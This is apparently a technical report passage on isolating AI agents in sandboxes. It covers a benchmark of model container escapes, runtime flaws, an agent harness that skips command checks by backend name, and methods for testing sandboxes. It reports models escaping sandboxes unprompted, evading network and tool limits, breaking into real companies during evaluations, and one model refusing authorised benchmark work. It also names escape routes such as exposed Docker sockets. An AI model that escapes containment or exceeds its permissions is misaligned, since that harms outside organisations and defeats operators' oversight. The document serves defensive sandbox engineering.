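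AISI's axes are broader than the seven properties. The host axis covers the kernel boundary, host files and privileges, while credentials and persistence have no axis of their own. Even a strict network setting may not stop an agent from learning about its operator. In one experiment, AISI put the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, blocked all external connections except proxies to language models, and told the agent to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, and worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and a timeline of the research. It got some of this from domain names in the network configuration and in security certificates. None of these details was a password, but an attacker could use such information to write a convincing message to the operator.

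### Can agents break out of containers?

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, measured how well models can break out of a container into its host. In their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, the container runs inside a virtual machine, and a line of text is hidden in a file on that machine, outside the container. The model has a shell in the container and succeeds if it submits the text. A model that breaks out is still inside the virtual machine, so the test does not endanger the computer it runs on.

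The 18 public scenarios each contain a known weakness. Four concern Kubernetes and its tools, eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the host's kernel. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a security professional would need, from under ten minutes to two hours. Two other experts largely agreed with the ratings. The first round tested nine models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 with its mini and nano versions, GPT-5.2, and the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had five attempts per scenario and 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt.

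Ten scenarios rely on a flaw with a number in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities. The other eight need no flaw, because an operator's settings leave a way out. Sorting them by difficulty separates the two causes fairly well:

| Difficulty | Scenarios from misconfiguration | Scenarios from software flaws | Success of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | 0 | about 100% |
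| 3 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 4–5 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The top figure follows from the others and the two models' overall success rates (49% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for GPT-5). By the same arithmetic, at least two-thirds of Opus 4.5's escapes used a misconfiguration. The easy scenarios included privileged mode, an exposed Docker socket and a writable host directory, which all occur in ordinary developer set-ups. An attempt often cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many.

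Smaller models did much worse. Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of attempts and GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. GPT-5.2, although newer than GPT-5, succeeded in only 27%. In 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens, and it often objected midway that it lacked authorisation. Its score probably reflects its tendency to refuse as well as its skill, and a safety case should not rely on a model refusing.

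AISI's summary of this first round, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, reported that no model had solved the hardest scenarios. That remained true for about two months, until Marchand and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. The paper gives 56% for Opus 4.5, probably the share of scenarios it solved at least once.

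Part of the newer models' gain may come from their larger budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the earlier one, since success rose steadily with the budget in the first round. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, a success rate of about 84% if it made all 90 attempts, and it crashed its own sandbox in each of those failures. The other three models crashed theirs in 47% to 65% of their failures. In some cases the whole virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel. If the container had been running directly on a user's computer, without a virtual machine, the attack could have crashed the computer.

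The models also found four ways out that the benchmark's designers had not intended. In two of them, the model reached the virtual machine over the network and logged in with well-known default credentials, without needing a flaw in the container. The designers were security specialists building a test of escapes, but they missed a network path and a login that a list of properties would have covered.

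The benchmark is best read as evidence of what a container can withstand once an agent tries to escape, whether for its own reasons or an attacker's. It does not show how often agents escape in normal use, because the designers planted the weaknesses, told the model to break out and gave it permission, and nobody was watching. But agents have also escaped without being told to. Anthropic reports that its models have left a sandbox to complete a task, and OpenAI's long-running model did so to publish its results.

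Misconfigured containers do very little to isolate an agent, and this was already true with models from 2025. During 2026, it also became true of containers with known but unpatched flaws. The benchmark does not test correctly configured and fully patched containers, or escapes from a virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with further container isolation inside it.

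### Flaws in container runtimes

Even a correctly configured container depends on its runtime to protect the host. In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three flaws in runc, the program that Docker and Kubernetes commonly use to start containers. Each could lead to a full breakout. Two affected every known version, and the third dated back to a release candidate for version 1.0, so hosts had been exposed for years.

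The attacks work only if the attacker can influence how the container mounts its files when it starts, for instance through an untrusted *image*, the packaged file system from which a container starts. The example command runs in a container that has already started, so it could not have used these flaws. An agent that writes a Dockerfile, the instructions for building an image, and then builds the image might have been able to use them, since Sarai confirms that Dockerfiles are enough. Many coding agents build images as part of their work.

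An operator who had checked the sandbox's privileges would have been much safer while the kernel boundary was unsound. Running the code without root, or mapping root to an ordinary user, blocked the first two flaws, and starting containers without administrator rights blocked most of the third. AppArmor and SELinux, which add access rules to Linux, helped less because the third flaw let an attacker bypass their labels.

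In June 2026, Karp (2026), in *[containerd] Patch releases*, announced fixes for five flaws in containerd, three of them critical. Containerd is a runtime that manages images and containers and uses runc to start them. One flaw could let an image run a command on the host. Another could give a restored container access to host directories and devices that its specification did not include. All five require a crafted image or permission to create pods. The people who independently found three of the five included researchers at Anthropic working with Claude and a Google team using Gemini. So models now help to find new flaws, whereas SandboxEscapeBench contains only known ones.

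A setting can also look right and have no effect. Kubernetes lets operators refuse any container that would run as root. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46680* (2026) describes a containerd flaw that let a crafted image pass that rule and run as root anyway. Anyone who relied on the configuration would have wrongly concluded that containers could not run as root, which is a reason to test a sandbox's properties as well as read its settings.

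The effect of a flaw can depend on the software around the runtime. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41579* describes a bug in runc that could let a crafted image delete certain files on the host or create links there. Docker's way of preparing the file system happens to prevent this. Docker's *CVE-2026-41579* lists containerd and Podman, a rival to Docker, as exposed. A crafted image could therefore change files on one operator's host but not on another's, even if both run the same version of runc.

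Operators also need to keep updating. Sarai's fixes arrived in runc 1.3.3, among other versions, but the bug that Docker prevents affects versions before 1.3.6. An operator who used Podman, updated promptly in November 2025 and then changed nothing would have been exposed to that bug. Similarly, containerd 2.3.1 fixed the flaw in the rule against root but still contained the five flaws that Karp announced, which were fixed in 2.3.2. A record that a sandbox property holds should therefore name the runtime and its version, and the operator should recheck the property whenever a new advisory appears.

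## Relaxing checks because of the backend's name

Whether Hermes Agent checks a shell command for danger depends first on the name of the backend that will run it. Hermes compares the command with its list of dangerous patterns if the backend is `local` or `ssh`, but generally skips the comparison if it is `docker`. A *name-based rule* like this sets monitoring by a label in a configuration file, regardless of what the environment with that label can reach. Hermes is a useful case because its developers have explained the rule publicly and revised it at least twice.

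### The exemption and its history

Nous Research's documentation, dated 25 November 2026, lists four built-in backends on which Hermes skips the dangerous-command checks: Docker and the cloud sandboxes of Modal, Daytona and Vercel. Container plugins can also be exempt, and two that are exempt are Singularity, a container system for shared scientific computers, and Sprites, which provides cloud microVMs. Commands run on the user's own machine, or on a server reached over SSH, still go through the checks. Nous Research justifies the exemption by saying that "the container itself is the security boundary". It recommends the exempt backends for production use, partly because they make approvals unnecessary.

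Third-party copies of Hermes's code, which may differ in detail from the official releases, show earlier forms of the rule. In a copy from March 2026, the developers' tests pass the checking function the command `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on the system, along with the word `docker`, and require the function to approve the command. Three more tests require the same for Singularity, Modal and Daytona. These calls don't include which host directories the container shares, so the function could not have treated a container with the user's project in it differently from an empty one. The exemption also switched off a separate scanner for tricks such as web addresses spelled with look-alike letters.

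By July, the function also took an input for whether a Docker container had access to host directories, and commands in containers with access went through the normal checks. According to a comment in the code, deleting such a container's workspace would delete files on the host. Singularity, Modal and Daytona remained exempt by name alone. The new input defaulted to "no host access", so any part of Hermes that called the function without setting it would have switched the checks off.

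The July code also applied the exemption before checking the fixed blocklist or the user's own deny rules, so neither had any effect on an exempt backend. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* (August 2026 copy) recommends a cautious starting configuration that combines the Docker backend with manual approval of flagged commands and a list of commands that must never run. The guide also explains that container backends skip the dangerous-command checks. A user who copied this configuration and shared no host directories would therefore have received no approval prompts for shell commands. If the August release still worked like the July code, the list of forbidden commands would also have had no effect.

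By November, user-written deny rules applied to every backend, including isolated containers, before any exemption. This is an improvement because a user who forbids `git push --force` is protecting a repository on another server, which a container around the agent does not protect. The November documentation does not state that the fixed blocklist also applies to every backend. Its description of the exemption also omits the July exception for shared host directories. That exception may well still be in the code, but a reader of the documentation would conclude that Hermes exempts Docker commands whatever directories the container shares.

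### The argument for skipping the checks

The reasoning behind the exemption has three premises:

1. A backend with this name isolates commands from the host.
2. An isolated command cannot harm anything that matters.
3. Preventing such harm is the only purpose of the checks.

Hermes can drop the checks if the backend's name guarantees isolation, only the host needs protection, and the checks have no other use. The second and third premises are doubtful, but the argument already fails if the name does not guarantee isolation.

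Hermes checks commands sent over SSH, even though a command on a remote server cannot directly delete files on the user's laptop. The reason given for exempting Docker would also exempt SSH, so the developers seem to require more than isolation from the host. Presumably, they check SSH commands because the server may hold valuable files. Exempting containers therefore also assumes that an environment with an exempt backend name contains nothing worth keeping.

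### The case for trusting the name `docker`

The best defence of the rule is that Hermes creates the Docker container itself, so its developers know in detail what configuration the name `docker` refers to. Hermes starts each container with fixed security options that remove all but three Linux capabilities, stop processes from gaining privileges, allow at most 256 processes and cap the size of temporary directories. By default, it forwards none of the host's environment variables to the container and does not share the directory from which the user launched Hermes. Third-party plugins can't register under the name of a built-in backend, so `docker` always refers to Hermes's own code for running containers.

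The rule also takes almost no time to apply, because it only compares two words. The same words always give the same result, and the agent cannot change that result through persuasion. A user can learn the whole rule from one sentence. Dropping needless prompts also helps safety by reducing approval fatigue.

This defence is largely right for a container with Hermes's default settings. The defaults avoid privileged mode and an exposed Docker socket, two of the misconfigurations that made escapes easy in SandboxEscapeBench. A flaw in the kernel or the container runtime could still let code escape, but a list of patterns such as `rm -r` would be a poor way to detect an attack on the kernel.

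Docker, the company, also argues for letting agents work without approval prompts in a sandbox, an idea in which it has a commercial interest. But its *YOLO Mode* recommends this only in "an isolated, disposable environment with scoped access and no real secrets", and a container does not necessarily meet those conditions. Docker's *17,600 Actions* advises operators to reject privileged workloads, host file mounts, direct device access and unrestricted host sockets unless the task explicitly requires them. This advice would be unnecessary if every Docker container were as isolated as Hermes's rule assumes.

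### What can vary under the same name

Hermes's security options stay fixed only until the user changes the configuration. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration* describes many settings that alter what code in the container can reach without changing the backend's name from `docker`.

Users can share their launch directory or any other host directory with the container, which can write to it unless they mark it read-only. The security options do not protect these files. Hermes leaves three capabilities in place, one of them so that root in the container can write to shared host directories. Even if the user shares nothing, Hermes by default stores the container's workspace on the host, in its own directory rather than in the user's project.

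The meaning of the name can also change between versions. A past change to the code shared the launch directory automatically, so that users didn't have to configure it. The current documentation describes this sharing as optional and warns that it gives the sandbox direct access to the directory. Both versions call the backend `docker`, so a user who relied on the name would not have noticed the difference.

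The credentials available in a container also vary. The user can list environment variables, such as a GitHub token, for Hermes to forward. Hermes automatically forwards variables that a *skill* (a package of instructions the agent can load) declares it needs, so loading a skill can give code in the container a new credential. Skills can also declare credential files, such as a Google login token, which Hermes shares with the container read-only. The code cannot change the token, but it can still use it or send it elsewhere.

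The container has network access by default, and one setting turns it off. Hermes also lets the user add any option that Docker accepts. The documentation's sample configuration includes an option that makes the container share the host's network, which can expose services meant to be reachable only from the host. Hermes puts the user's options last so that they can override its own, and Nous Research warns that conflicting options "will silently weaken isolation".

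Two compatibility settings have similar effects. On some Ubuntu machines, a packaged version of Docker rejects part of Hermes's hardening. The user can make the container start by dropping the option that stops processes from gaining privileges. Users can also run Podman under the name `docker`, although the runc bug CERT.hr described exposed Podman and not Docker.

The harness cannot always tell from the user's configuration how a container is set up. Hermes normally keeps one container running and reuses it in later sessions. Users can also choose to let several *profiles* (separate sets of settings) share a container. The profile that starts the container determines its image and shared directories, and Hermes ignores different settings in the other profiles until someone removes the container.

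Suppose a `work` profile shares `/home/user/project` with the container, and a `research` profile shares nothing. If `work` starts the shared container, an agent running under `research` can delete the project even though the `research` configuration gives it no access. To detect that a host directory is exposed, a harness would have to inspect the running container, because the `research` configuration doesn't list the directory.

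### Cloud backends and the provider's promise

With Docker, Hermes at least issues the command that creates the container. With Modal, Daytona or Vercel, the provider builds the environment, and the user relies on the provider's description of it. Nous Research rates the isolation of all three as "Full", although it describes Modal's sandbox as a virtual machine, Daytona's as a container and Vercel's as a microVM. The rating therefore doesn't reflect the main difference between them, which is how each sandbox is separated from the host's kernel.

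That difference matters less for the user's laptop than it would with a local sandbox. Code that escapes from a rented sandbox reaches the provider's machine, not the user's, and could then threaten the provider or other customers. A cloud backend therefore protects the user's host from escaped code better than a local container does, even if the provider's isolation is weaker than advertised.

However, Hermes itself copies files between the host and the remote environment. On the SSH, Modal and Daytona backends, it uploads parts of its own directory, including credential files, skills and cached files. When it shuts the remote environment down, it copies changed files back to their original places on the host, along with new files from the synchronised directories, such as a skill that the agent created remotely. But it never overwrites upload-only credential files on the host, and it refuses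 to unpack archives larger than 2 GiB.

If an agent runs `pip install examplepkg` on the Modal backend, the package's installation code could add an instruction to one of the copied skills. At the end of the session, Hermes would copy the altered skill to the user's machine, where an agent might load it in a later session that runs on the `local` backend. The code would have changed the host's files without escaping its sandbox. If Hermes behaves as documented, then, a backend called `modal` does not isolate commands from the host, even in an ordinary set-up where neither the user nor the provider has made a mistake.

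Restoring the dangerous-command checks would not solve this problem, because they do not flag `pip install examplepkg`. A better remedy would be to stop copying skills back or have the user review changes to them. The example weakens the reason for the exemption more than it supports the checks.

### Plugins that exempt themselves

Hermes also accepts backends from outside developers. Nous Research's *Terminal Environment Provider Plugins* explains that each plugin has flags that describe it to Hermes. One of them, `skip_container_guards`, turns off approval of dangerous commands. Others cover, for example, whether the backend is remote and how it handles file paths. Before this system, Hermes kept fixed lists of backend names in multiple places. If a developer adding a backend missed one, Hermes treated the new backend wrongly there.

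The flags are better than a list of names because each covers a separate question, so a plugin can use container-style file paths without claiming the exemption. If reading `skip_container_guards` causes an error, Hermes keeps approvals on, which is the safer choice.

But the flag only records what the plugin's author claims. The author may be a company that sells the sandbox and wants customers to see as few prompts as possible, or a hobbyist who has misunderstood what the sandbox isolates. Nous Research has isolation tests for backends that serve many customers at once, including one that plants a file on the host and checks that the agent's file tools never touch it. Developers can run these tests on their own backends, but the documentation describes no requirement to pass them, or any other test, before the flag takes effect.

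A plugin's author can also leave a gap in the sandbox by mistake. Nous Research gives the example of a plugin that extends the `local` backend with bubblewrap, so that shell commands can't see certain host files. The plugin inherits a setting that lets Hermes's file tools work directly on the host, and unless the author turns it off, those tools bypass the sandbox. Hermes 0.22.5 and earlier ignore the author's correction, so whether the plugin confines the file tools can depend on which version of Hermes a user runs.

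### Hard cases

The table applies the rule, as described in the November documentation, to five set-ups. It covers only harm to the host and excludes unknown flaws in the sandbox.

| Set-up | Name | Dangerous-command checks | What commands can do to the host | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable container with no shared directories or credentials | `docker` | Skipped | Very little | None |
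| Container with the user's project shared and writable | `docker` | Skipped (but kept in the July code) | Delete or alter the project | Too lax |
| Container with access to the host's Docker daemon | `docker` | Skipped | Take control of the host | Too lax |
| Third-party backend that claims the exemption | The plugin's own | Skipped | Depends on the plugin | Too lax if the claim is false |
| Disposable virtual machine with Hermes running inside it | `local` | Kept | Very little | Too strict |

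The name-based rule works well for the disposable container. If an agent runs `rm -rf build && pip install examplepkg` there, it deletes a copy of `build` and installs a package in an environment that the user will throw away, so an approval prompt would not make the host any safer.

When the container shares the user's project, the same command can delete a week of work. The July code catches this case with almost no extra work, because Hermes already has the list of shared directories that it passes to Docker. Low overhead and predictability are therefore weak reasons to rely on the backend's name instead of a property that the harness sets itself. But the July function receives only a yes or no about host access. It cannot distinguish a writable project from a read-only dataset unless another part of Hermes has already done so, and it may therefore restore checks that the user does not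 need.

Access to the Docker daemon, the background program that creates and manages containers, is more dangerous than access to a shared project. *Docker implementation of hermes-agent with support for docker terminal backend*, the guide to a third-party package of Hermes, calls access to the Docker socket "effectively root-equivalent" on the daemon's machine. The July exception probably covers a socket shared as a host file, but probably not a daemon the code can reach over the network, since no host directory is involved.

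Even where Hermes kept the checks, they would be a poor defence against an agent with control of the Docker daemon. The published patterns cover commands that stop a container or point the Docker client at a different daemon, but not commands that start a new container. The right response is to remove the agent's access to the daemon, which a rule that can only switch pattern checks on or off cannot do.

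The third-party package also shows that the name `local` is a poor guide to isolation. The package runs Hermes in a container and gives it the socket so that it can create other containers for the agent's commands. Those containers do not need the socket, so the `docker` backend may be well isolated. If the user switched to `local`, however, commands would run in Hermes's own container, where access to the socket can lead to control of the host.

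A disposable virtual machine produces the opposite error. E2B, a company that rents out cloud sandboxes, offers one with Hermes already installed. The agent's commands run in the same environment as Hermes, so Hermes classes the backend as `local` and keeps the checks on, even though the user's own computer is elsewhere. For unattended work, E2B points users to the option that turns approvals off. This removes the needless prompts, but Hermes then relies on the user's judgment instead of the backend's name to decide whether checks are needed, and it verifies neither. E2B also warns that its sandboxes can reach the open internet by default.

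Exempting every `local` backend that runs inside a container would be the wrong fix. Nous Research instructs users of its official Docker image to share their Hermes data directory with the container. That directory can hold API keys, stored conversations and the agent's skills, and the container can write to it. From the inside, this may look much like a disposable environment, but deleting files in the shared directory would delete the user's data on the host.

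Users are also more likely to notice a pointless prompt than a check the harness wrongly skipped. They can complain about the prompt or change a setting right away, but they see nothing unusual after a skipped check until a command does damage. Developers who adjust a name-based rule in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it laxer over time, even if wrongly skipped checks do more harm.

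### Labels in Claude Code and Kubernetes

Claude Code has a mode that approves every action automatically. It reportedly refuses to start in this mode as root unless it detects that it is in a sandbox. Such an exception can make sense because root can change almost any file on a laptop, but in a container it may have few real powers over the host. Whether the exception is safe depends on how Claude Code detects a sandbox. If it relied on a label, the exception would have the same weakness as Hermes's rule, because the label would not establish what root can reach.

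Kubernetes uses a name to choose a pod's isolation. To run a pod under gVisor, an operator usually names a *RuntimeClass*, such as `gvisor`, in the pod's configuration. The RuntimeClass is a separate record that links this name to a second name, the *handler*. On each machine in the cluster, or *node*, the container runtime has its own configuration that links the handler to the program that starts the container.

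The name `gvisor` does not guarantee that gVisor is used at either step. An administrator could link the class to a handler that starts ordinary containers, or configure the handler differently on two nodes. If a node has no such handler, Kubernetes visibly fails to run the pod. If the handler exists but starts the wrong program, the pod may run normally without the isolation its configuration appears to request.

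This indirection lets developers request a sandbox without knowing how each node provides it, and lets administrators replace the software behind the name without editing every pod. But a harness that skipped checks for every pod labelled `gvisor` would rely on the configuration of each node where such a pod might run. An administrator could later change that configuration without changing anything the harness reads.

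## Checking a sandbox by inspection and by test

An operator can check whether a pod labelled `gvisor` really runs under gVisor by reading the settings that the node's container runtime applied, or by running a command in the pod whose output differs between gVisor and the host's kernel. Most sandbox properties can be checked in the same two ways. *Inspection* means reading the configuration that the runtime reports. A *negative test* means attempting a forbidden action from inside the sandbox, and it passes if the action fails. Both methods depend on an honest operator, because a dishonest one could report false settings or stage a test. Users who can't trust the operator need other evidence, such as statements signed by the hardware.

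### Reading the configuration

For a Docker container, the command `docker inspect` prints the settings Docker created it with. These include the mounted host directories and whether the container can write to them, the capabilities the operator added or removed, the user the code runs as, the network mode and the environment variables. Reading the settings is quick and doesn't change the container. The output also lists every mount, including any missing from the user's own configuration, as can happen with Hermes's shared container.

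The inspector should check the running sandbox, because its settings can differ from the saved ones. Docker Sandboxes, for example, can share a directory of agent skills from the host. Docker notes that an existing sandbox keeps its mounts until someone recreates it, so changing the default to read-only doesn't affect a sandbox that can already write to that directory. For Claude Code, Adlam, in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, recommends opening the `/sandbox` panel in the environment where the agent will work, because the panel shows the configuration after all overrides.

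Published standards help an inspector decide which settings to look for. The CIS Docker Benchmark, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, pairs its recommendations with commands for auditing them. Many of the commands for checking running containers are `docker inspect` queries. The benchmark recommends against using privileged containers, mounting the Docker socket and sharing the host's network. It also recommends against mounting sensitive host directories, but its examples are system directories such as `/etc` and `/usr`, so a container that can delete everything in `/home/user/project` could pass that check.

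Kubernetes publishes three Pod Security Standards: privileged, baseline and restricted. According to Podala Narasimha, the restricted standard blocks privileged pods, use of the host's namespaces and direct mounts of host directories. *Admission control* can enforce it by having the Kubernetes server reject any request for a pod that breaks the standard. The inspection then happens automatically, before the sandbox exists. But a pod can meet the restricted standard and still have a working API key in an environment variable and open access to the internet. The standard also doesn't require gVisor or any other separate kernel.

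Inspection shows the rules someone set for the runtime, so it misses flaws in the software that enforces them, such as the containerd flaw that let containers run as root despite a rule against it.

The container's own record also omits some relevant facts. `docker inspect` shows the name of the container's network but not the firewall rules that control where its traffic can go. If a harness sets an environment variable for a single command, the container's settings won't list it.

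Other facts are easy to see but need interpreting. An SSH agent is a program that signs logins with the user's keys. If the host has one, Docker Sandboxes forwards a connection to it into the sandbox. The keys stay on the host, so a search for key files in the sandbox would not find them. Code in the sandbox can still request signatures, which may be enough to log in to the user's servers.

Documentation doesn't always make clear what a setting does. Docker's page on sandbox security in one place describes the shared skills directory as read-only by default, and in another as writable unless the user opts out. Trying to create a file in that directory would quickly show which description is correct.

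### Trying what should fail

The checklist below applies both methods to the seven properties, using the limits set earlier for the agent that runs `rm -rf build && pip install examplepkg`.

| Property | Settings to read | Action to try from inside | Result if the property holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel boundary | The runtime, and the program behind its name | Read the kernel's start-up messages | They come from the sandbox's own kernel |
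| Host files | Mounts, and whether each is writable | Create a marker file in the project directory | The attempt fails and no file appears on the host |
| Egress | Network mode and egress rules | Connect to the package index, a server the tester owns, the host and the cloud metadata service | Only the package index answers |
| Credentials | Environment variables, mounted files and sockets | Search for a fake key that the tester planted among the host's login files | The search finds nothing |
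| Privileges | User and capabilities | Change the owner of a system file | The attempt fails |
| Resource limits | Processor, memory and process limits | Start 250 processes that do nothing | New processes fail once there are 200 |
| Persistence | Volumes, and whether the harness reuses sandboxes | Write a marker file, end the session and look for it in the next one | The file is gone |

The test actions are harmless even if the sandbox fails. The planted key opens nothing, and a stray marker file is easy to delete. Running `rm -rf` on the real project would also test the sandbox, but a failure would delete the project's files.

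An action can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. For example, a connection attempt fails if the server is down or the container has no program for making connections. Each negative test therefore needs a control, which is a similar action that should succeed. In the egress row, the control is connecting to the package index. If that fails too, the network may be broken. The tester should also confirm from the host that their own server is up, and check its log afterwards, because a request may have reached the server even though no reply came back, and a request alone is enough to send out a stolen key.

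gVisor has a simple test of this kind. Its documentation suggests running `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's start-up messages. Under gVisor, these come from gVisor's own kernel and name it. This would detect a RuntimeClass called `gvisor` whose handler starts ordinary containers. The test should use an image that the operator trusts, because a crafted image could contain a fake `dmesg`. It also establishes only which kernel the code is using.

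Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) assembled a much larger set of 51 tests, *SandboxEval*, for systems that run code written by language models. Nineteen check whether code can read information about the system and its files, 17 whether it can change files and permissions, 8 whether it can communicate with the outside, and 7 whether it can carry out dangerous operations such as exhausting the disk or gaining root. They ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff was already well configured, running untrusted code under gVisor and the restricted Pod Security Standard, with resource limits, read-only copies of data and a network policy that blocked nearly all traffic.

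All eight attempts at outside communication failed on Dyff. The same attempts succeeded on a research laptop, so the failures probably weren't caused by broken tests. But the suite also found environment variables containing sensitive values, including keys, and the team reviewed whether the container needed them. None of the measures in Dyff's configuration addressed environment variables. An inspector who only confirmed that Dyff followed the restricted standard would have missed the keys, though one who read the variables would have found them.

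Many of the SandboxEval results are weaker evidence than direct tests would give. To avoid doing damage, Rabin and colleagues did not carry out the riskier actions. Instead, they checked whether the code had permission to change a file and inferred from that whether it could. This precaution is reasonable for most purposes, but it amounts to inspection from inside the sandbox and would miss a flaw that lets code write without permission. The suite also counts an action as denied if the code failed to return the expected outcome, so a comparison such as the laptop is important.

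A test covers only the route it tries. For example, Docker Sandboxes allows connections to many domains by default, including every address that ends in `googleapis.com`. It would correctly block a test connection to the tester's own server, but code in the sandbox could still upload files to storage that an attacker rents from Google.

Several cases from autumn 2026 involved routes that a simple test would probably have missed. Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data outside the approved networks. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on domain-name lookups and reached an outside chatbot. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」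 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) covers cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, including one in which Claude used a link-shortening service to get around a limit on its web-fetching tool.

### Between the check and the command

Inspection and testing both show the sandbox's state at one moment, but the agent's command runs later, when that state may have changed. Security engineers call this a gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. Suppose a harness inspects a container at 9:00 and finds no network. At 9:05, a colleague attaches the container to a network so that another job can download a file, which Docker allows without a restart. When the agent runs a script at 9:10, the container has internet access, but the harness still has a record of a successful check.

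Admission control also has this gap, because it examines a pod when someone creates or changes it and can't detect a later change to the firewall or the node. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190, 2017) refers readers to the CIS benchmark for suitable settings, but recommends assessing and enforcing them continuously because one-off scans do not scale.

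Continuous testing would be slow, and most properties change only when something else does. It makes more sense to repeat the relevant checks after certain events:

- *A new or changed mount.* The host-files check has to run again, and so does the persistence check if the directory outlives the session.
- *A new credential.* This includes one that a skill or plugin brings with it. The egress check has to run again too, since stealing a key also requires a way to send it out.
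- *An update to the image, runtime or kernel.* A new image can run as a different user or contain a program that gains root. A runtime update can fix one flaw and introduce another.
- *A restored snapshot.* A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk and sometimes its memory. Restoring it can bring back a deleted credential or an unpatched package, possibly on a host with different network rules. A check made before the snapshot says little about the restored sandbox.
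- *A change to the egress rules.* Even a new entry for one download site can open a route for uploads.

A harness can detect most of these events if it records the container's identifier, exact image, mounts, egress rules and runtime version at the time of each check. Before it sends a command, it compares this record with the running sandbox. If anything differs, it treats the affected properties as unverified and returns to its normal checks until someone has repeated the tests. Someone could still change the sandbox between the comparison and the command, so the operator also has to prevent changes during a session, for example by building a new sandbox from a fixed specification for each session and giving nobody else the right to alter it.

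Some changes happen outside the sandbox. An egress rule may list an IP address that is later reassigned to a different service. The owner of an approved site may add an upload feature. A made-up company name in a test may become somebody's real web address, which is close to what happened in the best-documented failures of 2026.

### Tests that were online by mistake

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. A common format is the *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Several companies use exercises built by Irregular, a security firm. Because the purpose is to measure what the model can do, it normally runs without the released product's safeguards, so safety depends mostly on the test environment.

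Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes exercises in which the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the environment was online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and writes that neither had known about the open connection. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations:

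- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public package index. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
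- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,006 test runs. The search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also turned out to be online. A fourth incident, from January, was found in those transcripts in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The first of the four break-ins had gone unnoticed for at least half a year, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected theirs.

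Meta had a similar case, in which one of its models exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Meta told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests, and that Irregular denied that this was a "sandbox escape". The denial seems right, since the models used a connection that was already open.

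In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. According to Google, as reported in *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), Gemini mistook the websites for authorised targets, stopped when it found that they belonged to real companies, and caused no damage.

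Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to a single exercise. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company name is unused, but it overlooked a little-known real domain. The prompt gave the target's internal addresses, and in most runs the model stayed within them. Irregular now wants to repeat the name check before every run, because people keep registering new domains. A better name check would not have prevented all the incidents, though, because Anthropic's came from different exercises, and publishing a package on PyPI did not depend on the target's name. All the incidents involved the open connection.

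A connection test before each run would very probably have caught the problem. A single request from the test environment to an outside server would have succeeded, contradicting the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. Anthropic lists validating internet access paths among the measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Watching trial runs would have been a poor substitute because, according to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a team that watched 1,000 complete runs would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident.

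However, a test request sent only from Claude's starting point might have failed while another machine in the exercise was online. Anthropic writes that the misconfiguration gave internet access to the machines that Claude accessed as part of the exercise. When an exercise involves moving from one machine to the next, the tester has to try the connection from each of them.

The tester would also have needed to know whether the connection was supposed to work, and the accounts differ on this. Irregular states that internet access was unintentional. But it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access, and a source told Sabin that the companies and Irregular were not fully aligned on how these "typically internet-enabled" tests should run. If Irregular's staff expected a connection, they could have run the test, seen it connect and carried on. For the test to reveal a problem,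 the companies and Irregular would first have had to agree in writing that the environment was offline.

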